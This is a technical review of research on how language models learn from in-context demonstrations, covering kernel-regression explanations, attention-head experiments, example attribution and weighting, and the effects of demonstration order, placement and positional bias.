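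Their theorem assumes that training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which a sequence of unobserved states produces the words. As the number of demonstrations grows, the Bayesian prediction then approaches kernel regression, apart from an error that depends on how much the prompt's task differs from the training text. The kernel compares what two inputs imply about the text that follows them. Exact Bayesian inference would need a chain of calculations that gets longer with every demonstration, which a model with a fixed number of layers can't carry out. A single attention layer can, however, compute the weighted average of labels that kernel regression requires. Real text isn't a mixture of hidden Markov models, so the theorem makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't establish it for real language models.

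Han and colleagues tested whether attention weights in GPT-J could predict the model's answers. For each attention head, they took the highest attention weight within each in-context example, added up these weights for each label and predicted the label with the larger total. On SST-2, the best head's predictions matched the model's answers 89.2% of the time and the correct labels 86.4% of the time.

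GPT-J has 448 heads, so picking the best one afterwards inflates the agreement. With one head for all six tasks, agreement ranged from 62% to 82%. The test is also only correlational, because Han and colleagues didn't change the attention to see whether the answers changed.

The kind of similarity seems to matter. On SST-2, kernel regression with two general-purpose sentence encoders scored 50% and 52%, no better than guessing. With features from GPT-J's best head it scored 79%, close to the 80.5% of GPT-J itself in that comparison. Two reviews of one film can be close in topic and opposite in sentiment, so an encoder that mostly represents topic would pick the wrong neighbours. These figures need some caution, because another result in the same comparison is hard to believe of a method that only averages labels. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a head reached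 97.4%, while GPT-J scored 38.3%.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression can't explain why the order of the examples matters, or why models sometimes do well with random labels.

### Queries and keys as a similarity score

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, intervened in the heads directly. They describe a head's query and key matrices as two "towers" that encode the end of the prompt and the label positions, respectively. The similarity between the two outputs determines how much of each label the head copies.

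Yu and Ananiadou gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:" and translated the key and value vectors of one such head into the vocabulary words they most resembled. At the first "bar", the value vector translated to words like "BAR" and "Barron", and the key vector to "kisses", "love" and "charms". At the last "foo", the key vector translated to "three", "two" and "twelve".

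The main experiments used Llama-7B and GPT-J on five classification datasets, with two "foo" and two "bar" demonstrations per prompt. They identified six heads in each model that supported "foo" and six that supported "bar". Disabling the six heads for the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

That drop alone isn't evidence of a similarity calculation. Guessing would give 50%, so the intervention pushed the models towards the other label. Disabling the "foo" heads when "bar" was correct raised accuracy to over 99%. The result shows that a few heads strongly promote one label word, but not what determines which examples they attend to.

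When Yu and Ananiadou exchanged the labels so that the right answer changed from "foo" to "bar", the "foo" heads in Llama gave 22% less attention to "foo" labels, and the "bar" heads gave 91% more to "bar" labels. In GPT-J, the decrease was 43% and the increase was 86%. The information the heads copied from each label did not change in a consistent direction, so the answer seems to have switched mainly because the attention weights changed.

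The sentences of the query's class were in the last two places in both versions, so heads that favoured recent labels would have shown the same shift. When Yu and Ananiadou put those sentences first, attention to their labels fell, so position accounts for some of the shift. The experiments on reader heads give cleaner evidence, because Gao and Gao changed the query's class and left the demonstrations in place.

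### Scoring examples by adding and removing them

Influence methods measure which examples matter, whereas a kernel only predicts this. The simplest measure, the leave-one-out score, is the change in performance when one example is removed. It undervalues examples that duplicate each other. Suppose accuracy is 60% without examples, 70% with either example A or example B, and 71% with both. Removing either one from the pair lowers accuracy by only one point, so both get low scores even though each alone raises accuracy by ten points.

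Shapley values avoid this by averaging over the sets an example could join. With *n* candidates and *V*(*S*) as the accuracy with set *S*, the value of example *i* is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]$$

In the example, A adds ten points to an empty prompt and one point to a prompt that already contains B, so its value is the average, 5.5. B has the same value, and the two values add up to the full gain of 11 points.

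An exact calculation needs the accuracy for every possible set, and 100 candidates have about 10<sup>30</sup> of them. *DemoShapley* therefore estimates the values from random samples:

1. Draw a few candidates at random and put them in a random order.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on a fixed development set, with only the instructions in the prompt.
3. Add the first example, measure again and credit it with the change, provided the change exceeds a threshold.
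4. Add the remaining examples one at a time, always crediting the newest one.
5. Repeat with new draws, keeping a running average for each example, until the averages settle.

Each new example requires another pass through the whole development set. With 400 candidates, 30 appearances of each and 200 development queries, that makes 2.4 million queries to the model. The method of Nguyen and Wong, who used 400 candidates and 200 development queries, needs fewer queries because they measure only complete prompts, and each measurement counts for every example in the prompt. If a prompt holds 20 examples, 600 prompts are enough for 30 appearances of each candidate, which takes 120,000 queries.

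Random orders are meant to average out the effect of position. But if each new example goes at the end of the prompt, the procedure always measures it in the place nearest the query, so the score may be too high for a model that favours recent examples.

Examples that score highly on one dataset can also improve accuracy on another. With sixteen SST-2 examples, GPT-J's accuracy on financial news was 65.2% when the examples had high Shapley values, 62.2% when they were chosen by Nguyen and Wong's measure and 53.2% when they were random. On a harder variant of a yes/no question task, selection made almost no difference, with accuracies of 56.8%, 55.6% and 56.2% respectively.

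These methods give each example one score for all queries, so they can't show whether it counts more for queries that resemble it. Nguyen and Wong also tested selection by similarity, which did barely better than random selection. Its average rank among seven methods, across all models and tasks, was 4.33, compared with 4.37 for random selection and 2.96 for influence. However, they chose one set of examples close to the development queries as a whole, whereas kernel regression would suggest choosing new neighbours for each query.

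A single score per example also misses interactions. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, describe each prompt by a vector *s* with a 1 for every candidate it includes and a 0 for every other. A linear surrogate, which is a cheap stand-in for running the model, predicts the model's loss as a constant plus a fixed amount for each included example. They replace it with

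$$g(s)=\sum_j\theta_j\,e^{-\gamma\lVert s-s^{(j)}\rVert^2}$$

where the *s*<sup>(*j*)</sup> are prompts with known results, and *θ<sub>j</sub>* and *γ* are constants fitted to those results. This kernel compares whole prompts and not sentences. The squared distance is the number of examples that are in one prompt but not the other, so the method predicts a prompt's result from prompts with similar contents. It can represent a pair of examples that help only together, which no sum of separate scores can.

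In Zhang and colleagues' test on in-context learning, the kernel version cut the linear model's prediction error from 0.8 to 0.4. To save time, they estimated most of the results from gradients instead of running every prompt, with an error of about 0.5%. On Qwen3-8B, they report 18% better attribution than earlier methods. However, they judge attribution against leave-one-out scores, which have the weakness illustrated above with A and B. Their model also can't represent position effects, because *s* doesn't record the order of the examples.

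### Giving examples explicit weights

If examples differ in value, adjusting their weights should improve the answers. Yang, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* (2023), using eight text classification tasks and five GPT-style models of up to 13 billion parameters. On SST-2 with four examples, the largest model scored 40 percentage points higher with the best weights they tried than with the worst, and 15 points higher than with the unweighted prompt.

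They applied the weights in two ways. One multiplies a head's attention to each example by that example's weight, then rescales the results to the same total. If four examples each have attention of 0.25, giving one a weight of 1.2 and the others a weight of 1 raises the first to 0.286 and lowers the others to 0.238. The other method multiplies each example's key vectors by its weight, which multiplies the match scores before the softmax by the same factor. A weight of 1.1 raises a score of 4 to 4.4, which makes that term in the softmax about 1.5 times as large. The same weight lowers a score of −4 to −4.4, so a larger weight doesn't always increase attention.

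Yang and colleagues chose the weights without extra labelled data by testing the model on the demonstrations themselves. They hid the label of one demonstration, had the model predict it from the rest of the prompt, and repeated this for every demonstration. They scored each set of weights by the average log-probability the model gave to the hidden labels. Across 50 random sets of weights in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this score had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.88 with accuracy on four tasks.

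Three possible weights for each of eight examples give 6,561 combinations. Yang and colleagues set the weights one example at a time, keeping the best value before moving on, instead of testing every combination. This takes 24 scores, each computed from eight predictions, or 192 queries to the model.

The gains were smaller than 15 points, since that figure comes from picking the best weights after seeing the test results. With eight examples and scaled keys, average accuracy over the eight tasks rose from 72.8% to 75.1% in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 59.1% to 65.9% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On SST-2, the largest model didn't improve (89.5% before and 89.4% after). Better weights may well exist, because choosing them with 100 extra labelled examples gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model 84.9% on SST-2, compared with 76.5% for the self-test and 64.9% without weights.

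Giving every example a weight of one leaves the model's own emphasis unchanged, and that emphasis may already be unequal. The experiment therefore shows that equal weights aren't always best, but the improvement could come from correcting an imbalance inside the model. The chosen weights are consistent with this explanation. The largest tended to go to examples at the start of the prompt, which a model biased towards recent examples would underuse. The quality of the examples doesn't seem to explain the weights, since those weighted 1.1 averaged 58.3% accuracy when used alone, compared with 65.2% for those weighted 1.0.

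### Correct examples that lower accuracy

An example can also have a correct label and still do harm. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* describes this with an "effective perturbed evidence mass", the share of a model's total weight that falls on a particular group of examples:

$$m=\sum_{i\in I}w_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here *I* is the set of examples the researchers edited, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the influence of example *i* on the answer to a given query. If 8 of 32 examples are edited and all have equal weight, *m* is 0.25. If each edited example counts twice as much as an unedited one, *m* is 16/40, or 0.4. The weights are theoretical, and the preprint doesn't measure them.

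The main experiment used SST-2 with 32 examples per prompt and 100 random draws. The edits reversed a sentence's sentiment and label while changing few of its words. A positive example that calls a film wonderful became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labeled "negative". The queries were not edited. The table shows accuracy in percent as the share of edited examples rises.

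| Model | No examples | None edited | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

With only edited examples, Llama-2-7B did almost 40 points worse than with no examples, although every label was correct. Replacing the sentences with neutral facts, such as a statement about the sunrise, lowered its accuracy only to 85.6%, so a lack of useful examples doesn't fully explain the loss. Kernel regression could explain it. A query that praises a film shares many words with an edited example, so a kernel that responds to wording would treat the two as close neighbours and copy the example's label, which is wrong for the query. Consistent with this, when only some of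 the examples were edited, accuracy fell less if the edited sentences looked less like the originals.

The edited examples can help when the queries have been edited in the same way. On such queries, Llama-2-7B scored 48.0% with unedited examples and 88.7% with edited ones, but Qwen3.5-2B fell from 39.2% to 15.8%.

Editing examples without changing their answers can also hurt performance. Adding irrelevant numbers to all sixteen examples cut Llama-2-7B's score on the harder maths problems from 50.5% to 28.2% but did not affect the 13-billion-parameter version. On the hardest logic problems, putting distracting facts in all eight examples lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 74.5% to 67.6% and Gemma-4 31B's only from 85.9% to 84.6%. Among current models, the problem seems to affect mainly the smaller ones.

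The preprint defines the usefulness of an example as the rise in error when it is removed, so a harmful example has a negative value. Removing edited example *i* changes the mass to

$$m_{-i}=\frac{m-w_i}{1-w_i}$$

When 8 of 32 equally weighted examples are edited, removing one edited example lowers *m* from 0.25 to 0.226. If all 32 are edited, *m* stays at 1 whichever example is removed. In this model, each example then has a usefulness of zero, even though the examples together do the most damage in this case. Scores for single examples can therefore fail to show a fault that the whole set shares.

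## How the order of examples changes the answer

Shuffling a prompt's demonstrations changes their order but not their sentences or labels, so the additive baseline and kernel regression both predict that the answer won't change. If all the demonstrations follow one rule, a changed answer can't reflect a change in the labeling convention, as it might if the labels were reversed partway through the prompt.

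### Early findings on order

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that reordering a few demonstrations could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. They traced part of the effect to recency bias, a tendency to answer with labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and proposed a correction called contextual calibration.

A bias towards the last labels in the prompt can greatly reduce accuracy without changing the average margin. Suppose every query in a balanced test has a margin of 1 nat, and a prompt ending in two "bar" labels adds 1.5 nats to "bar" for every query. Complaints, for which "bar" is correct, then have a margin of 2.5 nats, and compliments have a margin of −0.5 nats. The mean is still 1 nat, but accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

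Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) compared many orders of the same demonstrations in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. On tasks such as SST-2 and AG News, the best orders came close to the state of the art and the worst were close to guessing, according to the summary in *Order Matters*, a later preprint by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025). Lu and colleagues also found that a good order for one model was not reliably good for another. This suggests that a good order mostly suits the biases of a particular model, since an order that explained the task better should help most models.

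### Reordering compared with choosing other examples

Many researchers have assumed that the choice of examples matters more than their order. To test this, Li and colleagues took ten sets of examples for each task, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions for each order. They used fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

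To define "the same order" for sets with different examples, Li and colleagues first put every set in a default order. For classification, they grouped the examples by label, sorted the labels alphabetically, and then sorted the texts alphabetically within each label. For maths problems, they sorted all the examples alphabetically. An order is then a fixed rearrangement of the default, such as "the third example goes first". Every classification set had two examples per label, so the same rearrangement gives each set the same pattern of labels with different texts.

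If *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the accuracy with set *i* in order *j*, the two sensitivity measures are

$$\text{order}=\frac1{10}\sum_i \operatorname{std}_j(a_{ij}),\qquad \text{selection}=\frac1{10}\sum_j \operatorname{std}_i(a_{ij})$$

Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across different orders of the same set of examples, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across different sets in the same order, averaged over the orders. Over all models and tasks, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.25, only 14% more. The table gives both for each dataset.

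| Dataset | Order | Selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| NYT Topics (9 topics) | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
| NYT Locations (10 places) | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |

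A ratio near one is easy to misread. Each accuracy can be split into four parts:

$$a_{ij}=\mu+s_i+p_j+c_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *s<sub>i</sub>* is how much better than average set *i* is across all orders, *p<sub>j</sub>* is how much better than average order *j* is across all sets, and *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the effect specific to set *i* in order *j*. This last term contributes to both measures, so the ratio would still be one if all sets were equally good on average and all orders were too.

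The ratio therefore means that two prompts with different examples differ only slightly more than two orders of the same examples, not that good sets and good orders are equally valuable. If no rearrangement is better than another across sets, a ratio of 1.14 implies that roughly three quarters of the variance between sets comes from *c<sub>ij</sub>*. Someone who tests two sets in one order each is then mostly comparing the orders they happened to use.

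Some of that luck may be noise from the test. If the model gets 10% of the 500 questions right under only one of two orders, and which order is random for each question, the two accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 1 point. This noise adds equally to both measures, which pushes the ratio towards one. It could explain much of Qwen2.5-7B's order sensitivity of 1.19 points.

Larger models were not always less sensitive to order. In the Qwen2.5 family, order sensitivity fell from 2.23 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.19 at 7 billion, but in Llama 3 it rose from 1.84 at 1 billion to 2.77 at 8 billion. GPT-5 Nano had an order sensitivity of 2.34 and a selection sensitivity of 1.98, the lowest ratio of selection to order sensitivity among the models. Li and colleagues did not test any leading commercial model.

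These spreads are standard deviations, while the tens of points from 2021 are a gap between good and bad orders, which is much larger than the standard deviation of the same results. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders are typically about three standard deviations apart, or 6 points here. The effect seems to have shrunk in newer models, but by less than a direct comparison of the figures suggests.

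### Why another measurement found a small effect

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. To justify leaving order out of their kernel surrogate, they ran Qwen3-8B on random orders of the same four demonstrations, using SST-2 and a puzzle about whether a coin still shows heads. The standard deviation of the loss was only about 11% of the mean, and they called order effects "relatively minor" in this setting.

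Most of the disagreement arises because the two groups compare the spread from reordering with different things. Li and colleagues divide the spread from choosing other examples by the spread from reordering, while Zhang and colleagues divide the spread from reordering by the average loss. The arithmetic is similar if we use error rate instead of loss. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points across orders. That spread is 10% of the mean error, so order seems minor by Zhang and colleagues' measure. If choosing other examples also produces a spread of about 2 points, order matters about as much as selection by Li and colleagues' measure.

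A standard deviation of 11% of the mean loss matters to someone who has to pick one order. Four demonstrations can be arranged in 24 orders. If the losses follow a bell curve, the best and worst orders would typically differ by about 3.9 standard deviations, or about 43% of the mean loss.

Averaging over queries also hides changes caused by the order. An order that favours "positive" lowers the loss on positive reviews and raises it on negative ones, so the mean loss changes less than the individual predictions do. Gao and Gao saw the same cancellation when they shuffled twelve demonstrations.

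The effect of order also depends heavily on the task. In the preprint *PLR*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) searched for good orders on several tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On film-review sentiment, the best order of sixteen demonstrations found by one version of their method gave 91.8% accuracy, the same as an arbitrary order. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the same method raised accuracy from 76.6% to 85.2%. A model that already recognises sentiment has a strong preference from pre-training, which the order of the demonstrations rarely overturns. A test on a sentiment dataset such as SST-2 will therefore tend to find less order sensitivity than a test on an unfamiliar distinction.

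### Order in long prompts

In classification, order should matter less when there are more demonstrations. In the additive example with eight demonstrations, where the last two count double, the total ranges from 2.77 to 8.32 nats depending on order. With eighty demonstrations, the same proportion of labels, and the last two still counting double, it ranges from 52.7 to 58.2 nats. Order still shifts the total by 5.5 nats, but that is far too little to change the answer.

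Real models seem to follow this pattern. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that Bertsch and colleagues (2025) and Baek and colleagues (2025) both found that order sensitivity declines as classification prompts get longer. Chung and colleagues also reproduced the low sensitivity, using five random orders for each prompt length.

They then tested maths problems, with worked solutions in the demonstrations, and concluded that for these problems the spread grows with the number of examples. The table shows their standard deviations across five random orders, in percentage points, for a second sample of examples that they used as a check. The longest prompts had 128 demonstrations in number theory and 90 in geometry.

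| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The spread across orders rises steadily only in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen3-8B it rises at the last step, in Llama-3.1-8B it peaks at 32 demonstrations, and in Qwen3-14B it doesn't rise. With only five orders, one standard deviation has to be about 2.5 times another before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the increase in Qwen2.5-14B is by a factor of 1.9. These figures support the claim that order sensitivity doesn't fade in reasoning prompts as it does in classification, but they are weak evidence that it grows.

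How well the model can follow the demonstrations may matter more than their number. The solutions in the table came with the datasets. When Chung and colleagues replaced them with solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself, all with wrong final answers, the model's spread with 16 demonstrations fell from 3.58 to 0.72 points, and its accuracy rose from 23.6% to 35.6%. The researchers suggest that a model can use its own style of reasoning more easily, even when the result is wrong.

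They also propose that a good order moves smoothly from one problem to the next, as a textbook does. To measure this, they turned each demonstration into a vector with a separate embedding model and computed the angle by which the sequence turns at each one. If **u**<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of the step from demonstration *i* − 1 to demonstration *i*, written as a vector of length one, the angle *θ<sub>i</sub>* at demonstration *i* satisfies

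$$\cos\theta_i=\mathbf u_i\cdot\mathbf u_{i+1}$$

An angle of zero means the next step continues in the same direction. Among random orders of 128 demonstrations, those with more turning tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.547).

A controlled comparison is better evidence than a correlation over a few random orders, which proves little. Chung and colleagues arranged the same demonstrations in two ways, both keeping similar problems close together. One arrangement favored smooth turns and the other favored sharp turns. The smooth arrangement did better in all sixteen comparisons, across two tasks, four prompt lengths and two models, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

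The same comparison is evidence against the idea that order matters more in longer prompts. Averaged over the two tasks and two models, the advantage of the smooth order fell from 4.1 points with 16 demonstrations to 2.7 with 32, 2.4 with 64 and 1.8 with 128. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, it fell from 7.7 points to 0.6. With many worked solutions, the model may have enough usable ones in almost any order.

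### Moving the whole block

*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) examines where to place the demonstrations as a group relative to the instructions and the query. The study kept five demonstrations in a fixed internal order and moved the whole block, testing ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks.

Chat models receive a system prompt with general instructions, then a user message with the query. Cobbina and Zhou placed the block of examples at the start or end of each. The table gives the average accuracy on MMLU over all ten models.

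| Position of the block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 33.6% |
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of the user message | 68.7% |
| End of the user message, after the query | 45.2% |

In pairwise tests, the position after the query was 18 to 21 points worse than each of the three positions before the query. Those three differed from each other by less than 3 points, and none of the differences were statistically significant. A large difference between the end of the system prompt and the start of the user message would have been surprising, because these two positions produce nearly the same text.

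The causal mask may explain the drop. When the query comes first, the model processes it before any demonstration, so its internal vectors for the query can't reflect the task. The prompt then ends with a completed example, which may also make it unclear which question the model should answer. Cobbina and Zhou suggest instead that early tokens have a disproportionate influence and that instruction-tuning data usually puts demonstrations in fixed places. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

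The best of the three positions before the query varies across models. The smallest model, Qwen-1.5B, usually did best with the block of examples in the system prompt, while Llama3-70B usually did best with it at the start of the user message. Examples sometimes work better after the query, despite the advice against putting them there. On GSM8K, moving the block from the very start of the prompt to the very end raised Llama3-70B's share of improved answers from 21.5% to 88%.

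Cobbina and Zhou call the overall pattern a primacy bias, but it concerns where the whole block of examples sits in the prompt. They never reordered the examples within the block, so a model could do best with the block at the start and still give the most weight to the block's last example.

### When the first examples weigh most

Models don't always give the most weight to the last demonstrations, but there is little direct evidence that they give more weight to the first. Cobbina and Zhou cite *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023), in which Wang, Cai and colleagues found that ChatGPT favoured labels listed earlier in the prompt. That finding concerns the order of possible answers rather than demonstrations, and a model could favour both the first answer listed and the last labelled example.

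Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in the Middle* that models often made less use of information in the middle of a long context than at the beginning or end. The first examples in a long prompt could therefore count for more than the middle ones, but not necessarily for more than the last ones.

The first demonstrations can also affect the answer indirectly, by influencing how the model stores every later example. An opening "walk, walked" could lead the model to store later ambiguous pairs, such as "put, put", as examples of the past tense. The opening pair could then matter more than any of the later ones, even if the model reads very little from it directly.

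On ordinary classification prompts, the weights that Yang and colleagues chose suggest the opposite, because the models seemed to need extra weight on the first examples.

### Choosing an order

When the order of examples changes the answer, one remedy is to search for a good order. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, but eight have 40,320 and sixteen have about 21 trillion, so testing them all quickly becomes impractical.

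Li and colleagues used the simplest kind of search, testing up to 128 random orders on labelled development examples and keeping the best. In classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set, and about 250 development examples sufficed. The 98% figure overstates the benefit of searching, because a random order may already come close to the best. For example, if the average order scores 75% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 128 will score about 80%, and an order picked at random will already reach 94% of the best score.

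They also found that the best order for GSM8K did no better than a random one on MATH, and vice versa. This is weak evidence about whether the principles of a good order carry over, because their method defines an order as a rearrangement of alphabetical positions, and the alphabetically third problem in one set has no connection to the third in another.

Batorski and Swoboda make the search more efficient with a Plackett-Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings. Each demonstration *i* has a score *θ<sub>i</sub>*, and the model fills the places in the prompt one at a time. The probability that a demonstration takes the next place is proportional to *e<sup>θ<sub>i</sub></sup>* among those still available, so the probability of a complete order *π* is

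$$P(\pi)=\prod_{r=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_r}}}{\sum_{j=r}^{n}e^{\theta_{\pi_j}}}$$

where *π<sub>r</sub>* is the demonstration in place *r*. With three demonstrations A, B and C that have scores of 1, 0 and 0, A comes first with probability 2.72/4.72, or 0.58. B and C are then equally likely to come next, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.29.

The search adjusts the scores step by step:

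1. Set all scores to zero, which makes every order equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of orders and measure the language model's accuracy with each on labelled training examples.
3. Keep the best fifth and change the scores so that those orders become more likely.
4. Repeat with new batches.
5. Draw several orders from the final distribution and choose the one that does best on separate validation examples.

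A single set of scores can't represent a rule such as "if A comes first, B should come second", so one version of the method, PLR-4, combines four sets. The table compares PLR-4 with the order in which the examples were drawn, a random search that tests the same number of orders, and GlobalE. GlobalE, from Lu and colleagues, ranks orders by the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, and needs no labelled examples beyond the demonstrations. The figures are average accuracies in percent over five classification tasks.

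| Model | Demonstrations | Original order | GlobalE | Random search | PLR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 70.7 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 |

PLR-4 beats the original order by 3 to 5 points in most of these cases, but random search is the fairer comparison. With four demonstrations, random search achieves nearly all of the gain, as expected with only 24 possible orders. With more demonstrations, it achieves about 40% to 75% of the gain, and the Plackett-Luce model adds another 1 to 2 points. GlobalE gained about a point on Llama and nothing on Qwen, so this early method doesn't seem to work reliably on newer models.

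The method also works on maths problems, where GlobalE can't be used because there is no fixed list of answers. With 32 demonstrations in their original order, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.3% across three maths datasets. Random search raised this to 38.4%, and PLR-4 raised it to 40.9%.

A version with a single set of scores did almost as well as PLR-4 in classification, averaging 78.4% on Llama with sixteen demonstrations, compared with 78.7% for PLR-4. Most of the achievable gain therefore seems to come from putting individual examples in suitable places, and little from particular combinations, but the search may have tested too few orders to find useful combinations.

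All of this requires labelled examples beyond those in the prompt, and Batorski and Swoboda repeat the search for every task. For classification, someone with 250 spare labelled examples could more simply add many of them to the prompt, which also makes the order matter less. Searching for an order makes more sense when the prompt has to stay short.

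## Why later examples pull harder

The causal mask is a plausible cause of recency bias, because the vector stored at the last label can draw on all the earlier demonstrations and so may reflect the task better than the one stored at the first label. But in a deep network the mask should also increase the first demonstration's influence, because information from it can reach the answer through every later position as well as directly.

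### The mask and the position encodings

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, turned this second effect into a theorem. If $A^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the attention that position *i* gives to position *j* in layer *t*, the cumulative weight of the original token *j* at position *i* is

$$P^{(t)}_{ij}=\big(A^{(t)}\cdots A^{(1)}A^{(0)}\big)_{ij}$$

The matrix product adds up all the routes from *j* to *i* that take one step per layer, multiplying the attention weights along each route. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the cumulative weight on the first token approaches one as layers are added, whatever the text is about. For every later token,

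$$P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t$$

where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. The later a token stands in the text, the faster its bound shrinks.

This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector never mixes with any other. Every other token attends at least slightly to the tokens before it, since the softmax never produces an exact zero. Each layer therefore moves some weight towards the start of the text, and none moves back.

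Position encodings, which give the model each token's position, can favour nearby tokens instead. A decay mask lowers the match score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Rotary encoding, which Llama models use, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, so the match score depends on the distance between the tokens. According to Wu and colleagues, both methods make attention within a layer fall off with distance, but the influence of the first tokens still grows as layers are stacked.

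The table shows the trade-off for a text of three tokens. In the second column, each token divides its attention evenly between itself and the tokens before it. In the third column, attention halves with each step back. The cells give the cumulative weights of the first, second and third tokens at the last position.

| Layers | Mask only | Mask and decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.29 / 0.57 |
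| 2 | 0.61 / 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.32 / 0.35 / 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.79 / 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.33 / 0.19 |

With decay, a one-layer network is biased towards the last token and a three-layer network towards the first. The architecture could therefore produce a bias in either direction, depending on the network's depth and the strength of the decay.

The theorem describes a simplified transformer in which each layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted average. In a real model, each layer adds to the residual stream, so a token keeps its own information and the drift towards the start should be slower. The first token of a few-shot prompt is also the attention sink, so a large cumulative weight there doesn't mean the first demonstration strongly influences the answer.

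### Measurements layer by layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (preprint, January 2026), Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh measured how much each position contributes to the prediction of the next word. They moved a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that the same words appeared in all ten positions. For each layer, they used layer conductance, a method that gradually changes the input from blank vectors to the real words and adds up how much of the resulting change in the prediction passes through each position.

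The tests covered GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. In the early layers, the last two words accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if all ten words counted equally. This share grew with depth in all four models, until nearly everything in the final layer came from the last word. The share from the first two words was highest in the early layers, where it exceeded 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and then fell.

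The growth with depth is weaker evidence of recency bias than it seems. Layer conductance measures the importance of a position's vector at a given layer, and by then the vector may hold information from earlier words. If a head copies something from the first word to the last position in layer 5, layer conductance attributes that information to the last position in later layers. In the final layer it attributes everything to the last position, because the model predicts the next token from that position's vector alone. So the results don't contradict Wu and colleagues, who traced information back to the original tokens.

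The early-layer figures are more informative and show a preference for recent words. Scrambling the words left the pattern almost unchanged (a correlation above 0.99), so the preference doesn't come from the content of the text. It also can't come only from rotary encoding, because GPT-2 and GPT-Neo show it too, and they learn a separate vector for each position, with no built-in decay with distance. Those two models must have learned the preference in training.

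However, none of these texts contained labelled demonstrations, and many demonstrations are longer than the ten-word window, so a preference for the last word or two doesn't imply a preference for the last of twelve examples.

### Readers that favour late labels

In experiments on reader heads, Gao and Gao directly measured the effect of position on labels. The heads' match scores rose by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last, where nats are units of attention score before the softmax, not of the margin. The last label therefore gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as a first label that matches the query equally well.

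This difference is large compared with the preference for the right class, which is only 0.2 to 0.4 nats in a single reader. If a reader has a class preference of 0.3 nats and a position gradient of 0.7 nats, it gives a label of the wrong class in the last place about 1.5 times as much attention as a label of the right class in the first. The sharpest readers give most of their attention to matching labels, so they must have a stronger class preference, and position should mislead them less.

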